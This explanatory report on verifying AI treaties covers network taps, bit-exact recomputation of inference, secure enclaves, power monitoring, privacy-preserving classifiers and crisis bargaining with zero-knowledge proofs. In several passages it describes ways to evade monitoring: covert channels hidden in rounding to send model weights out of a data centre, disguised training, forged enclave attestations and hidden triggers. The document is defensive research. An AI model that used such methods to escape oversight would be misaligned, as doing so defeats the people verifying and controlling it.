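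Recording everything sounds expensive, but the text that AI models produce is small compared with the computation behind it. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. The outgoing traffic is then

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second.

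Over a year, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. At early 2026 prices, hard drives for the prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the verifier's share to 2 petabytes, and the prover could compress its data or rebuild the formatting when needed.

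Hashing packets in larger groups also protects the prover's secrets. Unlike ordinary commitments, these hashes include no added random value, so they hide the traffic only if it is hard to guess. If a hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could try every possibility almost instantly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could recover meaningful text of up to about seven tokens within a month. With 100 packets per hash, guessing becomes infeasible.

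Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway in hardware. They simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in their example. Most of the parts are familiar, however. The German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable taps to record trades, and researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. It would test the electronics, but not a real site's physical security or the system's resistance to attack by a state.

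### Why the repeated answer must be identical

Because rounding on AI chips depends on the order of additions, repeating a computation may give slightly different numbers and occasionally a different word. If a verifier accepted small differences, a dishonest prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token from the best published statistical checks. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days. They regard this as by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

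Tolerance also makes disputes harder to settle, since an operator could blame any discrepancy on rounding. If honest computations always matched exactly, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, finds that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. In tests with common inference software on Nvidia chips, the same computation gave exactly the same result each time as long as five conditions were the same:

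- the type of chip
- the model's weights
- the way the software divides the model among chips
- the versions of the software
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover needs to record just one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Earlier software gave consistent results by making the computation independent of the batch size, which reduced output by about 20%, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported a version with minimal slowdown. The exceptions in these tests were a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A treaty could require operators to use alternatives to these routines.

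The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. Its results matched those of four chip types bit for bit on one of the two main building blocks of a small language model. On the other, more complicated block, it matched all 71 million values compared for a 4,000-token text.

Such imitation is slow, but random sampling keeps the total computation low. Checking 3,200 average-length requests a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy at least 30 server processors. If 0.1% of the records were false, a day's checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

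The evidence is weaker for training, which the treaty in the opening example limits. Cankaya tested only inference. Training involves further calculations, and some common software for them adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, and leading developers tend to prefer them because they make training more stable. But nobody has yet shown an exact imitation of a training run. The program also doesn't yet cover models that use only part of their weights for each token, as most leading models do.

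### Replacing the sealed facility with proofs

Cankaya calls recomputation "plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "plan B", to be used if they become the better choice. The sealed facility is the only place where the verifier's programmable machines handle the prover's secrets, and every monitored data centre might need one. With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier would not need a computer near the secret data, and neither side would have to guard the facility.

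The taps would still be needed alongside the proofs. A proof can show that a recorded answer came from a certain model, but only the hashes from the cable show that the recorded answer is the one that left the data centre. In the terms of structured transparency, the taps provide input verification, and the proofs provide input privacy and output verification.

Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. Using the speed of the 2024 system zkLLM on a model with 13 billion parameters, Cankaya calculates that 100 additional chips in a data centre with 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. That covers only one request in 1.6 million, but if no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips. FlashProve and other recent systems are much faster, so computing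 the proofs is no longer the main obstacle to verifying inference.

Rounding is a harder problem. The fast proof systems work on an integer version of the model, while the taps record what the original version produced on real chips. Either the operator would have to run the integer version for all its users, or the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding step by step. Cankaya's program reproduces the rounding in ordinary software, but doing so inside a zero-knowledge proof is an open problem.

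### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave would make much of this machinery unnecessary if both states could trust its signed statement of which program it ran. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists claims a developer might support this way, for example that it ran a certain safety test with a certain result, or that a training run stayed below a limit. Ansari concludes that enclaves on AI chips need further research before they are good enough for this purpose.

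One reason used to be scale. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, introduced in 2022, an enclave covered either one chip or a whole group of connected chips assigned to a single user. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the later B300 generation supports protected groups of one, two, four or eight chips within a shared network. Nvidia says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips. Frontier training runs are still much larger. A run on 16,384 chips would need 228 such racks, and the verifier would have to combine the statements from all of them and confirm how the racks were connected.

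Speed is less of a problem. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1% to 3% for inference on a well-configured system, compared with 30% to 40% under standard settings. The loss grows with the amount of encrypted traffic between chips, so protecting training may slow it down more.

The bigger problem is that the state under suspicion would have the machines for years. Companies developed enclaves largely for cloud computing, where the machine's owner is a business with a reputation to protect. A state that wants to break a treaty has more reason and more resources to attack its own hardware. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that researchers with physical access defeated the latest enclaves of all three leading chipmakers at low cost, and SC Media adds that neither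 Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce a validly signed statement about a computation that never took place, and the verifier could not detect the forgery from the signature alone.

Ansari argues that a treaty only needs hardware that shows when somebody has broken into it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This standard is more realistic than requiring hardware that nobody can break into, but it depends on regular inspections and a seal that a state can't replace unnoticed. Enclaves would then rely on physical security, as taps do, and would still require trust in the manufacturer.

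### Six layers of verification

Neither taps nor enclaves have to work alone. Baker and colleagues, drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all the questions by itself:

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record or attest what each chip ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
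| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | They need new sensors and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Much depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
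| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies and intercepted signals | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Enclaves belong to the first layer, and Cankaya's taps belong to the second. The sealed facility corresponds to the small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for analysing data from taps and sensors.

The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. If three layers would each miss a violation 30% of the time, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But taps and sensors both depend on secure buildings, so a state that defeated the guards might defeat both. Whistleblowers and spies don't depend on secure buildings, which makes them valuable even though nobody can say how often they would succeed. Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little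 preparation, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) supports the third layer. Kimpson clamped a probe around part of the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like while the chip did permitted work (answering requests or sitting idle). It then flagged any current that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work.

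The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results come from a single chip and a small model, so they don't establish how well the method would work in a large data centre or against a determined state.

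An alarm means only that the chip's work didn't match the declaration, but combined with the taps, it could help the verifier choose which moments to check. Kimpson notes that power use gives a much tighter limit on hidden work once the verifier can repeat the declared work and see how much power it should have taken.

### Objections to the traffic design

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the two states would need at least a chip-tracking system that both trust. Without one, a government could work with its companies to build data centres that the verifier does not know about and therefore cannot tap. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it outside the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical. The problem may also get harder with time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that as the number of chips needed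 for a violation falls, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

The draft also points out that a failed check doesn't reveal its cause. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Based on the failure rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If the verifier treated every failure as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it excused them all, a state could pass off cheating as hardware failure. Cankaya and colleagues propose testing the system thoroughly beforehand, so that both sides know what ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding. The draft doesn't specify those steps.

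Intelligence agencies are also very good at breaking into computers, and one might doubt that any monitoring system could withstand them. Cankaya replies that a state that has signed a treaty and wants to keep its benefits must avoid being caught even once. Cheating is unattractive if

P × L > G,

where P is the probability of detection, L is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain. If the gain is worth a tenth of the cost, a detection probability just above 10% is enough. The system therefore doesn't have to be perfect. But a state could rehearse its attack on a copy of the equipment until it was confident of success, which would make P smaller than the designers believe. Cankaya acknowledges this and relies on the variety of the layers, since an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once, every time. The argument also fails if the gain is large enough, for example if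 a state believes that a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage.

Much of a data centre's traffic may have nothing to do with AI models. Servers also send error reports, temperature readings and maintenance data, which nobody can recompute from the declared work. Because the taps hash this traffic too, the sealed facility could check that its volume stays within an agreed limit. Cankaya asks specialists how much outgoing traffic an operator could realistically explain in full, and the question is still open.

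Cankaya argues for recording every request, even under a treaty that only limits the size of training runs, because a total for computing power doesn't show whether a state used an approved model or what it used the model for. The sealed facility can check the model against the approved list. Determining what the model was used for requires interpreting the requests and answers, and at millions of checks a day, software would have to do that.

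## Running a monitoring classifier on data the inspector never sees

Network taps and recomputation can establish which AI model answered a request, but not whether the request was part of a weapons programme. Many treaty violations are hard to define with a simple rule. For example, the builders of a secret uranium-enrichment plant buy high-strength steel, vacuum pumps and frequency converters, which ordinary factories buy too. An experienced analyst might recognise a suspicious combination of buyers, quantities and dates, and so might a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort records into categories such as "suspicious" and "normal". Privacy-preserving machine learning could let inspectors run a classifier on purchase records, factory video or sensor readings that stay with their owner.

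### Garfinkel's protocol in a treaty

Garfinkel describes a policing protocol of this kind as a "limiting case" of what might one day be possible. It adapts a proposal by Andrew Trask, replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multiparty computation. Technology companies keep their users' data, and a government agency develops a classifier that looks for signs of a crime. An independent auditor confirms, before and during use, that the classifier's false-alarm rate stays below a set maximum. The companies then enter their data into a joint computation, and the agency enters the classifier's parameters. Only the agency receives the output, a list of people the classifier rates as sufficiently suspicious. It can then ask the companies for more data about them if a judge approves.

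For the enrichment example, a treaty version could work like this:

1. The states agree on the records to check, such as all purchases of certain industrial goods. Companies and ministries in the inspected state keep these records.
2. The inspectors train a classifier on past cases and simulated ones.
3. An auditor whom both states accept tests the classifier, and the inspectors seal it in a commitment.
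4. The record holders and the inspectors run the secure computation.
5. The inspectors receive only the reference numbers of records that score above an agreed threshold.
6. A joint commission decides what the inspected state must disclose about each flagged record, starting perhaps with an invoice and ending with a factory visit.

Garfinkel would use different classifiers for different crimes and let the threshold depend on how serious the crime is. A treaty could likewise set a lower threshold for signs of an enrichment plant than for signs of a minor reporting error.

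The policing protocol assumes that companies can read their users' data. Where they can't, Garfinkel suggests that individuals could split their data into shares held by several independent bodies. Companies could do the same under a treaty, so that neither their own government nor the inspectors would hold a readable copy of their business records. The Estonian tax-fraud project mentioned earlier split data this way.

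### The Estonian prototype

In 2013 the Estonian government proposed that companies report their invoices to help the tax authority find value-added tax fraud, which cost the state an estimated €220 million a year. The president blocked the law, partly because the resulting database would contain almost all of the country's business secrets. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, describes a prototype that could do the analysis without such a database.

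In one design, a company's software splits each figure in its declaration into shares and sends them to servers run by the tax authority, the traders' association and a state registry agency. The servers compute risk scores together, and only the tax authority receives the scores. It can then request the detailed records of risky companies.

The prototype used three fixed rules instead of a trained model:

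- If a buyer reports larger purchases from a seller than the seller reports selling to it, the program flags the buyer.
- If a company's itemised sales fall below a set share of its declared total, such as 30%, the program flags the company.
- If the program flags a company, it also marks that company's trading partners as potentially risky.

Developers with no special training in cryptography spent three and a half person-months on analysis and programming. They tested the system on artificial data for up to 2,000 companies. From these tests, Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that hardware costing about €20,000 could process a month of Estonian data (50 million transactions from 80,000 companies) in ten days.

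The tax authority accepted that the prototype protected data better than existing technology, but it had two objections. The prototype took ten days to do processing that the authority did in three, though the developers expected to make it about ten times faster. The new system would also have required the authority's risk analysts, who kept their methods secret, to agree on the algorithms with the other hosts. Meanwhile, the president let a revised law pass that gave companies more time to adapt, and the authority went ahead with an unencrypted system.

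The prototype shows that a simple version of Garfinkel's protocol is feasible. The reasons for rejecting the prototype apply only partly to treaties. Estonia could use an unencrypted system instead because its parliament can compel companies to hand over invoices. A state has no such power over a rival, so without secure computation it may get no data at all. According to *Students and Taxes* (2016), statisticians used the same software in 2015 to link real government tax and education records and study whether students with jobs were more likely to graduate late.

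Two features of the Estonian design would be useful in a treaty. First, the tax authority could compare totals computed from the secret invoices with the public part of each company's declaration. Inspectors could compare total purchases with other countries' export statistics, which would make it harder for the inspected state to leave out records. Second, the other hosts could block the tax authority if it tried to extract individual records through repeated queries. An inspected state that acted as a host could block such queries too, but it could also block legitimate checks.

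### False alarms as disclosure

Suppose a month's computation covers 100,000 purchase records, ten of which belong to a secret enrichment plant. The classifier detects 99% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate records. The expected number of flagged records is

0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 99,990 ≈ 10 + 100 = 110.

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. If the state were complying fully, the classifier would still flag about 100 records.

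In ordinary monitoring, a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. Here it also exposes private data, because the inspectors can resolve an alarm only by learning more about the purchase. Secure computation protects the other 99,890 records, but about 100 legitimate buyers a month would have to explain their purchases. The system's privacy therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the cryptography.

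False alarms are also unlikely to be random. The legitimate purchases that look most like those of an enrichment plant may come from missile factories or naval shipyards, which the state particularly wants to protect. The Estonian rules had a similar bias. Sellers often evaded the tax by leaving out a sale, and the program would then flag the buyer who had honestly declared the purchase, along with that buyer's other trading partners.

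A stricter threshold reduces this exposure. Suppose it lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the sensitivity to 80%. The classifier then flags about eight real violations and ten legitimate records. It misses two more violations than before but exposes 90 fewer legitimate buyers. This could be worthwhile, because the inspectors may need to catch only one of the plant's ten purchases to find the plant. Even with a sensitivity of 30%, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if the misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a state that knows how to disguise one purchase can disguise the others in the same way.

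The auditor can measure false alarms much more easily than missed violations. As with the data-centre records, 3,000 random checks without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%. To establish a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, the auditor would need to test the classifier on 299 violations, and it would have to detect every one. There are far too few known cases of secret enrichment for this, so most test cases would have to be simulated. The measured sensitivity would then apply only to violations that resemble the simulations. Once the system is running, follow-up inspections will reveal false alarms, but missed violations will usually stay hidden.

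### Who may inspect the classifier

The inspectors have the same reason for secrecy as the Estonian risk analysts. If a state learned that the classifier heavily weights frequency converters, it could buy them through an unrelated company. The inspected state, however, worries that the classifier may search for something outside the treaty. For example, the inspectors could train it to flag deliveries to a submarine base. The list of flagged records would then help them identify the base's suppliers, even if the joint commission refused to disclose anything more.

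Commitments address part of both concerns. The inspectors commit to the classifier after the audit, and the inspected state commits to its records before the computation, so neither side can change its input later. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed classifier produced the flags from the committed records, without the state ever seeing the classifier.

The auditor still sees the classifier and could reveal it to either side. The succinct proof of accuracy that Garfinkel suggests could remove the need for an auditor. The inspectors would prove how many errors the sealed classifier makes on an agreed set of test records. The inspected state could add its own test of invented records that resemble its legitimate secrets. If the classifier flagged none of 2,000 invented deliveries to submarine bases, the state could be 95% confident that it flags at most about 0.15% of such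 deliveries. The inspectors would have to seal the classifier before seeing the test so that they couldn't train it to pass.

Such a test could miss a hidden trigger, like the name of one supplier, just as a hazard test could miss a secret phrase that unlocks a language model. The inspected state can protect itself further by limiting the input data. If the holders enter only the type of goods, the quantity and the date, the classifier can't search for a supplier or a destination. But the omitted data might also have revealed an enrichment plant.

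The alarms gradually reveal what the classifier flags. When the inspectors ask about flagged records, the state learns which ones triggered an alarm, so it could enter fictitious purchases to find out what else does. The inspectors could hide the real alarms among requests about randomly chosen records, but adding 110 random requests a month would double the number of records the state has to explain. They could also replace the classifier regularly, but each new version would need another audit.

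### OpenMined's trials with secure enclaves

AI evaluation involves a similar conflict, because the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret. OpenMined has used its PySyft software to test secure enclaves as a solution. In a treaty, the classifier would correspond to the AI model and the inspected state's records to the test questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The participants used the old language model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set as public stand-ins for their secrets. Each side provided a mock version of its asset so that a researcher could write the evaluation program without seeing the real assets. Both sides reviewed and signed the program. An enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud then received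 the assets, ran the program and sent the results to the researcher.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the assets and running the program took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call and the assets were not secret. Rival states would need much longer. The trial also left the model's architecture visible, which treaty inspectors might want to hide.

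In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the trial mainly as a way to keep test questions from developers, who could use them to raise a model's score. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the Singapore institute and the industry group MLCommons.

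The trial showed that separate organisations can agree on a computation and run it while each protects a valuable secret. It didn't test whether the arrangement would survive an attack by one of the participants. The enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to hide their prompts from Google. Rival states would face the physical attacks on enclaves described earlier.

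*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the only special power of the host that launches the enclave is to turn it off. A treaty would need to count an unexplained shutdown as a refusal to cooperate. Otherwise the host could stop any computation it expected to go badly.

The software around an enclave also needs checking. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the enclave had measured its software. An insider could have used these files to run malicious code while the attestation still looked valid.

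Enclaves are fast enough to run language models, which could help inspectors judge requests to an AI data centre. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model on private text inside an enclave, supervised by a second model from a different developer. Under a treaty, the second model could check that the first model's answers contain only the agreed category and no details from the text, but both states would have to accept the second model too.

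### What encrypted inference costs

A well-configured enclave slows an AI chip by only a few percent. But countries that trust neither the chip's manufacturer nor its host would have to use homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation, which are much slower.

Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly. Using their open-source system Themis, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, in 366.4 seconds on one H100 chip. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that the same model and text length took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one chip needs roughly a hundredth of a second, so the overhead is now around ten thousandfold, compared with Garfinkel's rough estimate of a billionfold.

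One chip would take 109 days to process 100,000 short purchase records at 94.5 seconds each, and 100 chips would take about 26 hours. BERT-Base, a much smaller model that developers often use to classify text, took You and colleagues 15 seconds. At that speed, 100 chips could process all the records in about four hours. A monthly check of short records is therefore practical for a state, but long documents or years of video would require far more computing power.

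The developers built these systems for cloud customers, who hold the key to their own data. In a treaty, the inspected state would hold the key and decrypt the flags itself, which is the weakness of homomorphic encryption noted earlier. The two states could instead split the key so that neither could decrypt anything alone. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server runs the agreed program, and they don't try to protect the model's weights. A treaty would need to protect the weights and check the program, and proving that the server ran the right classifier would take more computation.

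Secure multiparty computation is also getting faster. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) report in *FuseFSS* that their system runs language models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its type and sends 9% to 16% less data. It needs two servers that don't collude, a condition rival states would meet better than most pairs of companies. But it assumes that both servers follow the protocol, which rivals can't take for granted, so the states would need a version that detects cheating. They would also have to jointly produce the secret random values for each computation, which Ma and colleagues assume a separate dealer supplies.

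The inspectors could combine a small model with a larger one to reduce both computation and false alarms. The small model would screen all 100,000 records under encryption, and the larger one would re-examine the 110 flagged records before anyone disclosed their contents. At 94.5 seconds per record, this would take less than three hours on one chip. If the larger model still flagged 95% of the real violations and cleared 95% of the false alarms, the state would have to explain about 14 records instead of 110. The benefit would be smaller if both models mistook the same shipyards for an enrichment plant.

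## Proving military strength in crisis bargaining

A state under inspection usually wants to show that it has no more weapons than it promised. In a crisis, it may instead want to show that it is stronger than its rival believes, so that the rival offers better terms rather than risk a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why this is difficult. We can use a simple version of Fearon's model to calculate what a zero-knowledge proof could add.

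### Why states fight when a settlement would be cheaper

Two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if A wins a war with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

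p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range, and it exists because war destroys something the two sides could have divided. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. The second assumption rarely fails in principle, because states can add payments or link one issue to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain.

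Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states may fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Zero-knowledge proofs are mainly relevant to the first.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. B wins with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts 0.5 or more. A weak B accepts 0.2 or more. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives a strong B between 0.5 and 0.7, or a weak B between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges don't overlap, so no single offer suits both cases.

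If A offers 0.5, it keeps the peace and the other 0.5. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Let w be the probability that B is weak. A takes the risk if

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5, which means w > 0.4.

At w = 0.6, for example, A makes the low offer, and the probability of war is 40%.

B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that if B can say anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war doesn't change.

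*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed on heads. In the example, A makes the same low offer whether peace or war follows, so private information explains the 40% risk of war but not the outcome of a particular crisis. A proof system could therefore lower the risk of war, but it would be hard to identify a war that it had prevented.

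### What a proof would change

A strong B could try to convince A with open evidence, such as its war plans, but A could use this evidence to prepare. If that cuts B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45, B's lowest acceptable offer falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and A will offer no more than that. If B says nothing, A makes a low offer and war follows, from which B expects 0.5. B therefore stays silent, although the war wastes 0.2 in total.

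Fearon finds a similar problem in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and so made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's mere claims about these advantages, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

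With a zero-knowledge proof, B could show that it is strong without showing why. Its chance of winning would stay at 0.6 and its lowest acceptable offer at 0.5. A would then be certain that a lower offer means war, so it would offer 0.5, and B would accept. In a civilian example, Google proved that it had an efficient quantum attack without publishing the attack.

The table compares the outcomes, assuming that every strong B uses a proof if it has one.

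| Probability that B is weak | Proof available | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no | 0.5, by fighting | 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0 |

In the first two rows, A receives the entire benefit of avoiding war. A strong B gets 0.5 either way, so even a small burden in preparing the proof would be a reason not to prepare it. A could promise in advance to give B slightly more, say 0.55, if B proves it is strong, and A would still do better than by fighting.

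If the two sides instead split the savings from peace equally, a strong B would get 0.6. It could then accept a proof that leaked some information, as long as the proof reduced its chance of winning by less than 0.1. Open evidence would still reveal too much, because it reduces that chance by 0.15.

### What silence reveals

In the last two rows of the table, there is no war for the proof to prevent. B is probably strong, so A offers 0.5 to be safe, and a weak B benefits from A's uncertainty. Once strong states prove their strength, silence indicates weakness, so A offers a silent B only 0.2. A weak B therefore gets 0.3 less than it would without the proof.

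Proofs can even leave B worse off on average. Before it knows whether it will be strong or weak, B can expect 0.5 without proofs but only 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41 with them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of games, in which a party is sometimes worse off for having hard evidence it can disclose. The result depends on what both sides expect. If A offers 0.5 to a silent B, a strong B does not need to prove its strength. But if a proof would gain it even slightly more than 0.5, a strong B will provide one, and A will infer that a silent B is weak.

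When states have many levels of strength and can prove them, the strongest do so, and silence then suggests that a state is not among them. The next strongest then have a reason to prove their strength, and so on until only the weakest are silent. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that the possibility of verifiable disclosure is often enough to reveal all private information. They also list exceptions, such as when disclosure has its own disadvantages or when others don't know whether a party can disclose.

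The second exception could be dangerous in a crisis. In the case in which B is weak with probability 0.3, suppose only 80% of strong states have a working proof system and all of them use it. The silent states are then the weak ones (30% of all cases) and the strong ones that can't prove their strength (14%). A will conclude that a silent B is weak with probability 0.30/0.44, or about 68%, and make the low offer. A strong B without a proof system will then fight. This crisis would have ended peacefully without proofs, but with them there is a 14% chance of war.

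### Facts and forecasts

B's 60% chance of winning is a forecast, so B can't prove it directly. B could prove facts relevant to the forecast, such as having 500 missiles of an agreed type or a working attack on some piece of software. A would then have to judge how much these facts affect B's chance of winning.

Fearon gives three reasons why states may disagree about who would win:

- Leaders may be carried away by emotion, such as a belief that their own soldiers are braver.
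- Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is so complicated.
- One side may know facts that the other does not.

A proof addresses only the last of these. In 1904, for example, Japan might have proved how many ships and guns it had, but there was no agreed measure of how well its army would fight.

The proof doesn't have to settle the whole disagreement, however. Suppose A believes it would win with probability p and B believes it would win with probability r. B wants at least r − 0.1, and A will give up at most 1 − (p − 0.1). An acceptable settlement exists if

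p + r ≤ 1.2.

If A estimates its chance of winning at 0.7 and B estimates its own at 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and no offer satisfies both. If the proof leads A to lower its estimate to 0.55, the sum falls to 1.15. Both would then accept a share for B between 0.5 and 0.55, because the costs of war allow for some remaining disagreement. A less convincing proof is enough when the war would be more destructive.

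### Why resolve is hard to prove

A state's bargaining position also depends on its resolve, meaning its willingness to endure the harm of conflict over an issue. Suppose A knows that B would win a war with probability 0.6 but not whether B puts the harm it would suffer at 0.1 or 0.4. The lowest offer B would accept is then either 0.5 or 0.2, so A faces the same gamble as before, even though the two sides agree on their relative strength.

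In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon points out that Germany also concealed its intentions. Its chancellor wanted to avoid looking like the aggressor, so he did not ask Britain directly what it would do.

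Garfinkel's doubt that cryptography is suited to proving resolve seems justified, because a proof needs data and no database records how much a government is willing to suffer. Russia could have sealed the minutes of a cabinet meeting and proved that they contained a decision to fight. But a government that intended to bluff could write such minutes too, and even a sincere decision can change within a day. Input verification fails here because an inspector has no physical object to compare with the record.

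States therefore show resolve through actions that a less determined state would be unwilling to take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public statements that would embarrass leaders if they backed down. Zero-knowledge proofs could support these signals. For example, a state that had called up 20 brigades might prove this to its rival without revealing where they were. However, the most convincing signals often make war more likely, and a proof would not make mobilisation safer.

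### When the problem is trust in the future

Some wars could happen even if neither side had any secrets. Suppose both states know that B would win a war with probability 0.6 this year but only 0.3 from next year on, because A is growing stronger. The disputed territory brings benefits every year, and both states value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. Fighting would cause each side losses equal to a tenth of the territory's total value.

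If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the total value. In peace, the most A can give it this year is everything. From next year A will offer only 0.2, because a weakened B will have to accept it. Since this year accounts for a tenth of the total value, peace is worth at most

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

to B, so it attacks. Both would prefer a permanent 60% share for B, which gives B 0.6 instead of 0.5 and A 0.4 instead of 0.3, but A can't bind itself to keep offering it. In Fearon's general version, B attacks if

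δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on the following year, and c_B is B's cost of war in units of one year's benefits. In the example the left side is 0.23 and the right side 0.01.

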